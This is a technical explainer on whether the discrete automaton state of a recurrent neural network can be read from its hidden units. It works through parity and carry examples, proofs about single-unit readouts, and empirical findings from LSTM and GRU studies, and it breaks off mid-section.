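# Reading the Discrete State of a Recurrent Neural Network from Its Hidden Units

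## What is the discrete state of a recurrent network?

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one symbol at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next as a fixed-length list of numbers. Each position in the list is a hidden unit, the number at that position is the unit's activation, and the whole list at one step is the hidden vector. Many tasks need far less memory than this list could hold. For example, checking whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s requires remembering only whether the count so far is even or odd. A network trained on this task can store that fact only in its activations, and training does not specify how. The question is whether an observer can tell from the activations which of the few memory states the network is in.

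The behaviour of some networks makes it reasonable to look for discrete states. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, van Rossem and Saxe (2025) trained recurrent networks on this odd-or-even task using only short strings, and the error also fell to zero on strings of up to 10,000 symbols. A small machine with a few internal states would explain this result, whereas smooth interpolation between training examples doesn't, since the long strings lie far outside the training range.

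### The network's update

The simplest recurrent network goes back to Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*. At each step its hidden units receive the new symbol together with a copy of their own previous activations. In today's notation:

hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

Here xₜ is the symbol at step t, written as numbers, and hₜ is the hidden vector. The matrices W and U hold the weights on the symbol and on the old hidden vector, and b is a list of constants. The function tanh acts on each unit separately and maps any number into the range from −1 to 1 (Elman's own units ran from 0 to 1). When a unit's total input is strongly positive or strongly negative, its activation stays near one end of the range and barely changes. Such a unit is called saturated, and it is almost binary. A further layer turns hₜ into the network's answer. Training adjusts the weights until the answers are right,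 but does not specify what any hidden unit should represent.

Another design, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), computes a candidate vector nₜ much as Elman's network does, then blends it with the old hidden vector. PyTorch, a standard software library, computes the blend as hₜ = (1 − zₜ) ⊙ nₜ + zₜ ⊙ hₜ₋₁, where ⊙ multiplies unit by unit. The gate zₜ is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that depends on the symbol and the old hidden vector. A unit can hold its value almost unchanged for many steps if its number in zₜ stays close to 1.

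A long short-term memory network (LSTM) carries a second vector, the cell state, which its gates partly erase and partly refill at each step. The network's memory is in both vectors, so in *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) joined them into one long vector before looking for states.

Linear recurrent models, including state-space models such as Mamba, drop the squeezing function and use hₜ = A(xₜ) hₜ₋₁ + b(xₜ). For any given symbol, the new hidden vector is a matrix times the old one plus a constant, so Chung, Choi and Kim (2026) call these models affine in *Rethinking State Tracking in Recurrent Models Through Error Control Dynamics*.

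### Automata, and when two histories are one state

A finite automaton is an idealised machine with a finite set of internal states, defined independently of how it is built. In *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems* (1959), Rabin and Scott specify one by its states, a table giving the next state for each combination of current state and input symbol, a starting state, and the subset of states in which the machine accepts its input.

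The parity machine, which solves the odd-or-even task, has two states, Even and Odd, and starts in Even. A 0 leaves the state unchanged and a 1 switches it. The machine outputs 1 in Odd and 0 in Even. On the input 1, 0, 1, 1, it moves from Even to Odd, stays in Odd, returns to Even and ends in Odd. Its outputs are 1, 1, 0, 1, and the last is correct because the string contains three 1s, an odd number.

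A history is the sequence of symbols read so far. Two histories count as the same state if every possible continuation, attached to both, leads to the same correct answer. The histories 1 and 1011 count as the same state because both contain an odd number of 1s, so their correct answers will agree whatever follows. The histories 1 and 11 count as different states because their correct answers differ even with nothing added. The task therefore has two states, one for an odd number of 1s and one for an even number.

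The current answer alone doesn't identify the network's discrete state. Suppose the task is to say whether the number of 1s in a string is a multiple of three. The correct answer is "no" after both 1 and 11. But adding another 1 turns 11 into 111, where the answer is "yes", and turns 1 into 11, where it is still "no". The task therefore has three memory states but only two answers, and the output alone can't distinguish the two states where the answer is "no".

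This definition also determines the smallest possible machine. The groups of equivalent histories can themselves serve as states, because equivalent histories stay equivalent when the same symbol follows both. The symbol a then leads from the group containing history x to the group containing xa. No correct machine can have fewer states, since a machine that reaches the same state after two histories must treat them identically from then on, which is correct only if they are equivalent. Rabin and Scott, who credit the result to Anil Nerode, conclude that the number of groups equals the least number of states in any automaton for the task. A machine with exactly that many states has one state per group, and the groups determine its transition table, so the minimal automaton is unique up to the names of its states (Har-Peled, 2020, *Algorithms & Models of Computation*).

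Some tasks have infinitely many groups, so there is no finite list of states to look for. For example, to recognise strings made of some number of 0s, a single 1 and then the same number of 0s, a machine must distinguish every possible number of leading 0s, which no finite automaton can do.

Larger automata can also be correct. For example, a four-state machine that tracks both parity and the last symbol gives the same answers as the two-state one. We can therefore infer from correct behaviour which distinctions a machine must make, but not how many unnecessary ones it also makes.

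### A few states, a continuum of vectors

A trained network, like an automaton, has a starting state, an update rule and an output rule. *Representing Formal Languages* (Michalenko, Shah and colleagues, 2019) describes the network in the same terms as an automaton and identifies the key difference as the state space, which in the network is continuous and has distances between states. The hidden state of a tanh network with 100 hidden units can in principle be anywhere inside a 100-dimensional cube, and no point in the cube is labeled "Even" or "Odd".

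On a real computer, a recurrent network has a finite number of possible hidden vectors. With 100 units stored in 32 bits each, there are at most 2³²⁰⁰. For linear recurrent models, *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* (2026) proves that if every layer has finitely many states, the model can recognise only what some finite automaton can. But an automaton with 2³²⁰⁰ states is too large to explain the network's behaviour, so researchers look for a small one.

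The kind of arithmetic a network uses can still affect what it can compute. *The Expressive Limits of Diagonal SSMs for State-Tracking* (2026) recounts a proof that Mamba-like models, whose transition weights are never negative, cannot solve parity at every length in finite precision. *An Algebraic View of the Expressivity of Recurrent Language Models* shows that this result holds for floating-point numbers but not for unsigned integers. Its counterexample is an unsigned-integer model that stores 15 after an even number of 1s and 7 after an odd number.

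A network small enough to write out in full makes the mismatch concrete. Take two hidden units with activations u and v, feed in the symbol as the number x, and start from u = v = −1. The new activations are:

u′ = tanh(10x + 5(u − v) − 5)

v′ = tanh(10x + 5(u − v) − 15)

This is Elman's update with hand-picked weights, and it solves parity. Here it runs on the same input as before, next to the parity machine, with activations rounded:

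| Step | Symbol | Automaton state | Correct output | Hidden vector (u, v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | Even | 0 | (−1, −1) |
| 1 | 1 | Odd | 1 | (1, −1) |
| 2 | 0 | Odd | 1 | (1, −1) |
| 3 | 1 | Even | 0 | (1, 1) |
| 4 | 1 | Odd | 1 | (1, −1) |

The hidden units are always (1, −1) when the parity is odd. When it is even, they are (1, 1) after a 1, and (−1, −1) after a 0 or at the start. The network therefore has two states for even parity, a distinction the task doesn't require, and neither unit alone encodes parity.

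A continuous memory can also drift, unlike an automaton's. Two 1s return a parity network to the state it started in, so an exact network must return its Even vector e to e and its Odd vector o to o. Chung and colleagues prove that if the update is linear, the two 1s preserve the difference o − e and any error along that line. A hidden vector that has moved a tenth of the way from e towards o is still a tenth of the way there after the two 1s, and later errors add to it. A tanh network can do better because saturation shrinks small differences. In the two-unit network above, an error of 0.1 in one activation shrinks to less than 0.001 in a single step.

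Their experiments mostly fit the theory. They trained networks on strings of up to 60 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 1,000, on parity and two harder tasks. The tanh networks were still at least 90% accurate at 1,000 symbols on all three tasks. The linear models were less consistent. A one-layer Mamba never learned parity, even at the training lengths, while a variant that allows negative weights stayed accurate up to 1,000 symbols on parity but only up to 100 on the other two tasks. As a rule of thumb, they treat states as readable while the typical spread of vectors within a state is less than half the smallest distance between the centres of two states.

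### Three readouts

Checking a guess about a network's state requires a correct answer to compare it with, and the usual way to get one is to run the network alongside the minimal automaton. Muškardin and colleagues start both in their initial states, feed each symbol to both, and record the hidden vector and automaton state after every step. The rows of the table above are a small example of such a dataset. Theirs used 2,000 strings per task, which gave roughly 10,000 different hidden vectors for each network. Because the labels come from the automaton, they name the state the network should be in. When the network has made a mistake, the label may not match its actual state, which is one reason to use this method with networks that have learned the task well.

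A readout is any rule outside the network that turns the network's activations into a guess about the automaton state. Its decoding accuracy is the share of steps at which the guess is correct. Common readouts differ mostly in what one must know before using them.

A unit readout decodes the state from one hidden unit, for example by whether its activation is above zero. Someone has to choose the unit, the threshold and what each side of the threshold means, usually by testing many units on labelled data. This method works poorly on the two-unit network. Reading "u is positive" as Odd is wrong whenever the state is Even and the last symbol was a 1. On long random strings, that happens at a quarter of the steps, so the decoding accuracy is 75%. Reading "v is negative" as Odd is also 75% accurate, because it is wrong whenever the state is Even and the last symbol was a 0.

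Clustering groups hidden vectors that lie close together and uses the labels only at the end, to name the groups. It needs a measure of distance and, depending on the method, a number of clusters or a neighbourhood size. The popular k-means method takes a number k and looks for k centres with the vectors packed tightly around them. With k = 3, it can perfectly separate the three groups of the two-unit network, two of which are then named Even. An analyst who set k = 2 to match the number of states in the minimal automaton would get the wrong clusters, because the tightest split on random strings puts Odd together with one of the Even groups, which brings accuracy back to 75%.

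A linear decoder needs the most information in advance. It scores each automaton state with a weighted sum of all the activations plus a constant, then picks the state with the highest score. Fitting the weights requires labelled vectors, so the analyst must already have an automaton in mind. A fair test uses strings that were left out of the fitting. On the two-unit network, the rule "Odd if u − v is greater than 1" is always right. But a decoder can only choose among the states in its labels, so one trained on Even and Odd cannot reveal that the network splits Even in two.

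### Three claims

When a readout scores well, people tend to treat three claims as one: that the state can be decoded, that the network is organised into such states, and that the network uses them.

Decoding is the weakest claim, and part of it is guaranteed for a network that is always right. The hidden vector and the symbols still to come determine all later answers. If two histories from different automaton states led to the same hidden vector, the network would give them identical answers on every continuation, including one where the correct answers differ. A network that is always right must therefore have different hidden vectors for different states, so some decoder must exist. Finding that a simple decoder works is informative because this argument allows the decoder to be arbitrarily complicated.

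Organisation also requires that vectors sharing a state lie together, and that each symbol move them to the group given by the automaton's table. A good linear decoder doesn't establish this, because a flat boundary can separate two clouds of points without clusters, as Muškardin and colleagues point out. Good behaviour doesn't establish it either. Cleeremans, Servan-Schreiber and McClelland (1989) already recognised this in *Finite State Automata and Simple Recurrent Networks*, where they asked whether hidden vectors form one cluster per state. Michalenko and colleagues test the transitions separately, with a measure they call transitional accuracy. They decode the state at one step, advance it using the automaton's table, and check whether the result matches the state decoded from the next hidden vector.

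To say that a network uses the information in a unit is to make a causal claim. Suppose the two-unit network gains a third unit with activation tanh(5(u − v) − 5), computed from the old u and v, and no weight leads out of it. A readout of this unit would decode without error whether the count was odd one step earlier, but setting the unit to any other value would change no later answer. Changing activations during a run to see the effect on later outputs is called an intervention, and it distinguishes this idle unit from the two working ones. Replacing (1, −1) with (1, 1) in the first two units halfway through a string flips every later answer.

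## Can one hidden unit hold the whole state?

In a one-layer Elman network, no single hidden unit can switch on and off exactly in step with parity, whatever the network's size or weights, even though parity has only two states and a saturated unit has two values. In the two-unit network above, for example, neither unit alone gives the state. One unit is enough for some other two-state tasks, such as keeping the carry in addition, because their input symbols act on the state differently.

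### How many states fit in a unit

A single binary unit can only divide the automaton's states into two groups, so it can hold the whole state only if there are just two states. With k binary units, a network can distinguish at most 2ᵏ states, so a task with five states needs at least three units.

That is the number of units needed to store the state, but updating it can take more. Horne and Hush, in *Bounds on the complexity of recurrent neural network implementations*, review the results for threshold units, which output 1 when their summed input reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. In the 1960s Minsky showed how to run any automaton with m states on a number of units proportional to m. Alon, Dewdney and Ott later proved that in a fully connected network the number must grow at least as fast as the cube root of m log m, which is much faster than log m. Horne and Hush needed only on the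 order of √m units because they let each update pass through several layers. For a million states, 20 binary units are enough to give each state its own label, while √m is 1,000. Many units in such a network may therefore compute intermediate results, and reading them one at a time need not give any part of the state's label.

This count doesn't apply to a graded unit, because its activation can take many values. *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) describes a unit that adds 1 to its activation whenever it reads a 1. Parity is the remainder when this total is divided by 2. The unit holds the state, but after t steps the total can take log₂(t + 1) bits to store, which eventually exceeds any fixed precision. Even when the unit has enough precision, its state is hard to read, because a readout would have to change its answer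 at every whole number.

### Parity with two threshold units

The two-unit network is easier to analyse with threshold units in place of tanh. Let h₁ and h₂ be the old activations, each 0 or 1, and let x be the new symbol. Both units receive the same sum:

s = x + h₁ − h₂

The new h₁ is 1 if s is at least 1, and the new h₂ is 1 if s is at least 2. The difference h₁ − h₂ is always the parity, 1 for Odd and 0 for Even, so s is the old parity plus the new symbol. Only three cases can occur:

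| How it arises | s | New (h₁, h₂) | New state | Share of steps on fair random bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even, then 0 | 0 | (0, 0) | Even | 1/4 |
| Even, then 1, or Odd, then 0 | 1 | (1, 0) | Odd | 1/2 |
| Odd, then 1 | 2 | (1, 1) | Even | 1/4 |

As before, the best guess from either unit alone is right 75% of the time, but random guessing is already right 50% of the time. Information theory gives a stricter measure. Before looking at the network, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the parity. When h₁ is 0, the state is certainly Even, so no uncertainty remains. When h₁ is 1, which happens at three quarters of the steps, the state is Odd with probability 2/3, and 0.918 bits of uncertainty remain. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.689 bits, so h₁ supplies only about 0.31 bits. By symmetry, h₂ supplies the same amount.

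Together, the two units supply the full bit, which is more than the sum of what each supplies alone. An analyst who scored units one at a time would rate both as mediocre and could miss that the pair identifies the state perfectly.

### Why no single unit can match parity

In a one-layer Elman network, the total input to any unit is a(h) + b(x), where a(h) depends only on the old hidden vector h and b(x) depends only on the new symbol x. Suppose some unit is on exactly when the parity is odd, where "on" means that a(h) + b(x) is at least a threshold θ. Let e be a hidden vector the network reaches after an even number of 1s, and o one it reaches after an odd number.

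The unit must be on when the network moves from Even to Odd or stays in Odd:

a(e) + b(1) ≥ θ and a(o) + b(0) ≥ θ

It must be off when the network stays in Even or returns there:

a(e) + b(0) < θ and a(o) + b(1) < θ

Adding the first pair of inequalities gives a(e) + a(o) + b(0) + b(1) ≥ 2θ, but adding the second pair gives the same sum as less than 2θ. Both can't be true, so no such unit exists. The same argument rules out a unit that is on for Even.

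The proof allows any number of other units, since a(h) can depend on all of them. It also covers tanh units read with one threshold, because tanh is strictly increasing, so a threshold on the activation is equivalent to a threshold on the input.

The same reasoning limits accuracy. For every pair e and o, the unit gets at least one of the four cases wrong. On fair random bits, the four cases are equally likely from the second step on, so the unit is wrong at least a quarter of the time on average. The two-unit network's 75% accuracy is therefore the best that reading one unit with one threshold can achieve on parity in any one-layer Elman network.

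The proof also explains why the network has three activation patterns for two states. If a threshold network used one pattern for Even and one for Odd, the patterns would differ in some unit, and that unit would match parity or its opposite, which the proof rules out. A tanh network also needs at least three vectors. Suppose it had only one for each state, e for Even and o for Odd. Reading 0 in Even and reading 1 in Odd would both lead to e. Since tanh never gives the same output for two different inputs, a(e) + b(0) would equal a(o) + b(1) for every unit. Similarly, the two transitions to o would make a(e) + b(1) equal a(o) + b(0). Subtracting the equations gives b(0) = b(1), which would mean that the symbol has no effect.

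Researchers knew about this limit in the early 1990s. *On recurrent neural networks and representing finite-state recognizers* (Goudreau and Giles, 1993) noted that for some problems certain networks have to implement a machine larger than the minimal one. *First-Order Versus Second-Order Single-Layer Recurrent Neural Networks* (Goudreau, Giles and colleagues, 1994) compared first-order networks, which add up their inputs as Elman's does, with second-order networks, which multiply old activations by input symbols. Second-order networks are strictly more powerful. First-order networks can still run any finite automaton if they have an extra output layer, but only by splitting some states into equivalent copies. If an analyst finds more groups of hidden vectors than automaton states, the extra groups may therefore be unavoidable rather than a flaw in the network.

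The units also have to feed into one another. Ring's *RCC Cannot Compute Certain FSA, Even with Arbitrary Transfer Functions* discusses networks in which each unit receives its own old activation but no other unit's. Kremer had proved that such a network cannot compute parity with threshold or sigmoid units (whose output is a smooth version of a threshold), however many it has. On the repeating input 0, 1, 0, 1, the parity runs 0, 1, 1, 0 and repeats every four steps, but the network's output can repeat only every one or two. The obstacle is the update rule, since two values are enough to hold parity's two states. Ring points out that a single two-valued unit could compute parity if its update could be any function.

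An Elman network can still solve parity. Ebrahimi and Memisevic trained one with 256 hidden units on strings of 2 to 10 symbols, and it was perfectly accurate on strings of 500 symbols (*Revisiting Bi-Linear State Transitions in Recurrent Neural Networks*, 2025). The proof implies that no single unit in that network tracks the parity, so a combination of units must hold the state.

### Ways around the proof

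The proof assumes that the readout uses one threshold and that the unit's input is a sum. Dropping either assumption lets a single unit hold parity.

Adding a third unit with the graded activation g = tanh(s − 1) to the threshold network shows what a second threshold does. The unit takes the values −0.76, 0 and 0.76, and the state is Odd exactly when g is near 0, so a readout with cut-offs at −0.4 and 0.4 is always correct. But on fair random bits the average of g is 0 in both states, so its correlation with parity is exactly zero. Ranking units by correlation would put this one last, even though it holds the whole state by itself.

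The third unit still depends on the other two for its updates. A single tanh unit could not keep parity this way on its own. Reading a 1 would have to move both outer values into the middle band and the middle value out of it. But for a fixed symbol, the new activation either only rises or only falls as the old one increases, so the middle value always lands between the other two. If they both land in the middle band, it does too.

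A more expressive update removes that problem. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) trained recurrent networks whose update is itself a small feed-forward network in *Opening the AI black box*, and searched for the smallest network that solved each of 62 tasks. Running parity on 10-bit strings needed a hidden state of only one number, as did 15 other tasks. The most demanding task needed 81 numbers.

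The other escape is multiplication. Grazzi and colleagues give a recurrence with a single number that starts at 0:

hₜ = a(xₜ) hₜ₋₁ + b(xₜ), with a(0) = 1, b(0) = 0, a(1) = −1 and b(1) = 1

A 0 leaves h unchanged, and a 1 replaces it with 1 − h, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. On the sequence 1, 0, 1, 1 the unit takes the values 1, 1, 0, 1, which are correct. The proof does not apply because the symbol now determines what number multiplies the old activation, so the unit's input is no longer a sum of two separate parts.

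Mamba-like models cannot do this, because their multipliers are never negative. During a long run of 1s, a unit's activation either grows or settles in one direction, and eventually successive steps look the same. Grazzi and colleagues extended the result to models whose units mix with one another, such as DeltaNet. In their experiments, diagonal models, in which each unit multiplies only its own old activation, did no better than chance on parity when the multipliers were restricted to between 0 and 1. With a range from −1 to 1, they made no errors on strings of up to 256 symbols after training on strings of at most 40.

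Multiplication can make parity very easy to learn. In one of the models that Ebrahimi and Memisevic study, each unit's activation is multiplied by a number that depends on the symbol, and nothing is added. If the number is negative for a 1 and positive for a 0, the unit's sign flips at every 1 and so gives the parity. They prove that a network of H such units with random multipliers learns parity from two examples with probability 1 − 2⁻ᴴ when only the output layer is trained. In their tests, the best runs were perfect on strings of 400 symbols. When the symbol also added a term to the activation, accuracy fell almost to chance. The success on parity did not extend to counting modulo 3, where the same kind of model, with trained multipliers, failed to generalise.

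*On the Role of Depth in the Expressivity of RNNs* (2026) also shows the saving in units. It tests networks on five independent parities at once, over sequences of 20 steps. Linear networks with multiplicative updates solved the task with as few as five hidden units, one per parity, while five copies of the two-unit network would take ten. One-layer tanh networks learned the task with fewer than 20.

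Gated networks in common use can do the same thing. A GRU can hold parity in a single unit:

zₜ = σ(10 − 20xₜ)

nₜ = tanh(−3hₜ₋₁)

hₜ = (1 − zₜ) nₜ + zₜ hₜ₋₁

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. GRUs also have a reset gate, which lets a unit forget its past when the gate is near 0, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* (2014). In this example the reset gate stays at 1, so the equations omit it.

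The unit starts at −0.995, which represents Even. When the symbol is 0, the gate zₜ is 0.99995 and the unit keeps nearly all of its old activation. When the symbol is 1, zₜ is 0.00005 and the unit takes the candidate value, which has the opposite sign to the old activation. A positive activation therefore means Odd, and the input 1, 0, 1, 1 produces the signs +, +, −, +.

The memory is also fairly robust. A run of 10,000 zeros shrinks the activation from 0.995 to about 0.3 without changing its sign, and two 1s bring its magnitude back above 0.97. So whether a one-unit readout of parity can work depends on the architecture. It will always fail in a one-layer Elman network with a single threshold, but it might work in a GRU if training finds such a solution.

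### The carry in addition

Adding two numbers digit by digit, starting from the right, also requires a two-state memory: whether there is a carry. In base 10, the new carry is 1 if the two digits plus the old carry come to at least 10. That is already a threshold on a sum, so one threshold unit can compute the carry and hold it:

c′ = 1 if x + y + c ≥ 10, and 0 otherwise

The rule for updating the carry is the same in another base, except that the base replaces 10. For example, the two-unit binary adder that Michaud and colleagues extracted from a trained network uses 2.

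The carry and parity both have two states, but their inputs act on those states differently. An input can do one of four things to a two-state memory: keep it, set it to 0, set it to 1 or swap it. In base 10, digits that total 8 or less set the carry to 0, digits that total 9 keep it, and digits that total 10 or more set it to 1. No pair of digits swaps it. In parity, a 0 keeps the state and a 1 swaps it, and the proof above rules out this combination.

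Every other two-state memory fits in one threshold unit, provided that each input can have its own weight. If no input swaps the state, the unit can feed its old activation back with weight +1. Inputs that set the state push the total above or below the threshold whatever the old state was, and inputs that keep it add nothing. If no input keeps the state, a feedback weight of −1 works the same way. An analyst who knows the automaton can therefore tell in advance whether a one-unit readout could work in a one-layer Elman network.

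An adder only has to remember the carry, but an Elman network's hidden vector must also contain the current digit of the sum, because the network computes its answer from that vector alone. In base 10, the two digits plus the carry can total anything from 0 to 19, and each total gives a different combination of answer and new carry. By the definition used earlier, the task has 20 states, which take at least five binary units. One unit can hold the carry, and the others have to represent the digit.

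### Units that noise pushed into saturation

Trained networks do form such carry units, at least when training pushes them towards binary activations. Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), in *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages*, trained Elman networks with 20 hidden units and added random noise to every update:

hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + hₜ₋₁ ⊙ ξₜ + b)

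Each number in ξₜ is a fresh random draw with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This noise makes a unit unreliable if its total input is near 0, since a typical draw moves its activation by up to 0.76. If the total input is 5, the same draw leaves the activation between 0.999 and 1. A unit can therefore give a reliable signal only by saturating. Training also penalised large weights, which pushed unneeded units towards an activation of 0. The noise has little effect on these units because it is multiplied by their old activations.

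The two pressures produced units that were either silent or almost perfectly binary. In a network trained without noise, a typical unit took values across the whole range from −1 to 1, so the binary code results from this training method and shouldn't be expected in every Elman network.

They trained networks on nine small languages, including parity, and on addition in bases 2 and 4. All the networks reached 100% accuracy on the validation data. One of the languages, Tomita 3, comes from a standard set of seven test languages over the symbols a and b. Tomita 3 contains the strings in which an odd run of a's is never followed by an odd run of b's. A third symbol marked the boundary between strings.

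In the Tomita 3 network, four of the 20 units were active, and their activations formed eight clusters out of a possible 16. For each input symbol, all the vectors in a cluster moved to the same next cluster. The clusters therefore behaved like an eight-state automaton, and merging equivalent states reduced it to the five-state minimal automaton for the task. Five states require at least three binary units, so no single unit could have held the whole state. The network used four and, like the parity network, had duplicate clusters for some states.

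Two tests checked whether the clusters were stable. The first used strings of a million symbols, while the training strings had fewer than 100 symbols. For each of two languages, 20 networks processed 100 such strings with 100% accuracy at every position. A standard LSTM began to fail on one of the languages, Tomita 3, after about 300,000 symbols. It failed much sooner on the other, which consists of strings that start with b and end with a, and so requires the network to remember the first symbol indefinitely.

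In the second test, a network started inside a cluster, had random noise added to its activations, and then read symbols. Averaged over all starting clusters and all five-symbol inputs, the spread around the expected cluster centres fell almost to zero within a few steps. This happened at noise levels from 0.05 to 0.2 on both Tomita 3 and base-4 addition. Saturation explains the recovery, as it does in the two-unit tanh network. Both tests are good evidence that the clusters act as states, but they don't show what any single unit represents, because they concern the whole activation vector.

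For base-4 addition, Oliva and Lago-Fernández concluded that one unit, unit 14, was "presumably coding the carry". Six units were active, forming 14 clusters, and only unit 14 had substantial weights leading back into the hidden layer. Their conclusion rests on these weights, because they measured the unit's activations but did not report how the activations compared with the true carry.

The inference that unit 14 stores the carry is stronger than "presumably" suggests. If unit 14 is the only route from one step to the next, everything the network remembers has to pass through it. A network that is always right must remember whether there is a carry, and a binary unit can't store anything more. The other feedback weights were close to zero on a colour plot, but that doesn't guarantee that they had no effect, which is the weak point of the argument.

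In a companion paper, *Separation of Memory and Processing in Dual Recurrent Neural Networks*, the same researchers, Oliva and Lago-Fernández (2020), compared activations with the carry directly. They plotted each active unit separately for steps with and without a carry from the previous step. In a base-2 network, one unit followed the new carry and another followed the previous carry. They describe the third as an exclusive-or gate, which is on when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The unit can't be an exact exclusive-or gate if the two digits reach it through separate weights, because the proof for parity also rules out a unit that computes exclusive-or from a sum.

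In base 10, ten units were active and the network made no errors on the test data. Only one of those units, which represented the carry, had a clear meaning. The other nine also had binary activations but no clear meaning.

The table compares the four networks. The number of states for the addition tasks follows from the possible totals, as in the base-10 example.

| Task | States | Fewest binary units possible | Active units | Units with a stated meaning | Basis for that meaning |
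|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomita 3 | 5 | 3 | 4 | none | – |
| Addition, base 4 | 8 | 3 | 6 | carry | weights |
| Addition, base 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 | carry, previous carry, exclusive-or | activations |
| Addition, base 10 | 20 | 5 | 10 | carry | activations |

The nine unreadable units seem to have been used to produce the current digit. When Oliva and Lago-Fernández added a feed-forward layer that received both the input digits and the hidden vector, the number of active hidden units in base 10 fell from ten to two. The new layer could compute the digit, so the hidden units only had to track the carry. Two units remained because the layer reads the hidden vector after the update. At that point the vector has to hold both the previous carry, which the layer needs for the current digit, and the new carry, which the network needs for the next one.

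## Do units in larger trained networks act as state indicators?

A few do. In networks trained on text or on a puzzle game, researchers have found single units that closely follow one property of the input, such as whether the current character is inside quotation marks. But other units often carry the same information, and no one has identified a meaning for most units in the text networks.

Nobody knows the minimal automaton for English prose or for good play in a puzzle game, so researchers instead use a label they can compute at every step, such as "inside a quotation" or "the subject is plural". Such a label is only part of the state the network needs, so a unit that follows it perfectly indicates only that part.

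### How to search for an indicator unit

The simplest method is to print a text, colour each character by one unit's activation and look for a pattern. These plots can suggest labels that nobody had thought of, but they cover few examples and don't measure how well a label fits the unit.

Once there is a label, a program can score every unit. One score is the decoding accuracy of a single threshold, but it can mislead when the label is rare. If 10% of characters are inside quotations, always answering "outside" is 90% accurate. The area under the curve (AUC) avoids this problem. It is the probability that the unit's activation is higher at a random step with the label than at a random step without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect separation, and 0 is perfect separation in the opposite direction. A third score is mutual information, the number of bits that a unit's activation gives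 about the label, as in the parity example above.

A unit can score high on one of these measures and low on another. The graded unit added to the parity network supplies the full bit, but its best accuracy with one threshold is 75%, and its AUC is 0.5, no better than chance.

Another approach is to train a linear decoder on all the units and rank them by the size of their weights. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) proposed a supervised method for finding the units most relevant to a task. Weights are hard to interpret when units carry the same information, because the decoder can divide the weight among them in many ways. L1, a common penalty on the total size of the weights, tends to put the weight on one such unit and leave its near-copies at zero, so the ranking makes the information look more concentrated than it is.

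### The best of thousands of units

When many units are searched, some will score well by luck. Suppose that 4,096 units switch on and off at random, independently of a label that is present half the time. On 100 examples, most units will match the label or its opposite about half the time, but the best will typically be right on about 69. With 10,000 examples, the best will be right only about 52% of the time.

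The remedy is to choose the unit, its threshold and its direction on one set of examples and score it on another, where a unit that did well only by chance will score about 50%. With text, the second set should come from different documents. Neighbouring characters have nearly the same activations and labels, so 10,000 characters from a few long quotations provide much less evidence than 10,000 independent examples.

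Fresh data doesn't help if the unit tracks something that usually accompanies the label. A unit that switches on at an opening quotation mark and fades over the next 50 characters would score well on any collection of short quotations. Only a long quotation would reveal the difference. The survey *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (2021) describes a unit that seemed to respond to horse racing until researchers generated new contexts for it and found that it responded to racing in general. A convincing test therefore needs inputs in which the label and its usual cues don't occur together.

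### Quotation marks and minus signs

Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) did the best-known early search by eye, in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*. They trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux kernel source code. They then coloured the text by each cell's activation and found cells that switched on inside quotations, comments and the conditions of "if" statements. Another cell started each line with a high value that fell with every character until the line ended.

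Tracking whether text is inside a quotation can be as hard as computing parity. In C, the language of the Linux kernel, the same character opens and closes a string, so each quotation mark (with a few exceptions) switches the state and every other character leaves it unchanged. In a one-layer Elman network, no single unit can indicate this state with one threshold. The proof doesn't apply to an LSTM because its gates multiply activations.

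The quotation cell also stayed on through a quotation of about 230 characters, although training could not directly pick up dependencies longer than 100. This makes it unlikely that the cell only responded to the opening mark. However, the evidence consists of selected examples, with no measure of accuracy over a whole text and no test of the effect of changing the cell.

The paper doesn't give the share of cells that were interpretable. In a blog post from the same year, Karpathy put it at about 5%, but didn't explain how he counted, and added that a large portion of the cells did nothing interpretable. The post also shows why one cell may not be enough even for a simple label. Wikipedia's markup opens a link with two square brackets, and one cell switched on only after the second, so something else in the network had to record that the first had appeared.

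Plots revealed less about a network with only 15 hidden units. In *Visualisation and 'Diagnostic Classifiers' Reveal how Recurrent and Recursive Neural Networks Process Hierarchical Structure*, Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema (2017) trained GRUs to read bracketed sums one symbol at a time and give the result. One way to do this is to keep a running total and a mode, which determines whether to add or subtract the next number. In (8 − (5 − 7)), the first minus sets the mode to subtraction, so the total goes from 8 to 3. The second minus switches the mode back to addition, and the total becomes 10. A closing bracket restores an earlier mode, so the network must also store the modes outside the current brackets.

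Hupkes and colleagues plotted the hidden units of the best GRU as it processed three expressions. Two units changed sharply when the mode went from addition to subtraction, but one of them had almost no weight in the output. Another unit responded to minus signs but seemed to have other functions too. They concluded that the plots were useful for forming hypotheses but not enough to settle them.

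They then trained linear decoders, called diagnostic classifiers, on all 15 units. The decoders identified the mode with 98–100% accuracy on expressions of up to five numbers, and 93% on expressions of nine. Decoded running totals had a correlation of 0.95 with the correct ones, compared with 0.52 for a rival strategy that works out each bracket separately. Accuracy was low on expressions whose brackets all close at the end, so the first strategy describes the network poorly in those cases. The researchers did not score the two mode units separately, so it isn't clear how much more accurate the decoder was than the best single unit.

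### Two units for grammatical number

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, searched by ablation instead, setting one unit at a time to zero and measuring how much worse the network did at subject-verb agreement. Their LSTM had two layers of 650 units and was trained to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. To continue "the boy near the cars" with "greets" rather than "greet", the network has to remember that the subject is singular. The test was whether it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one.

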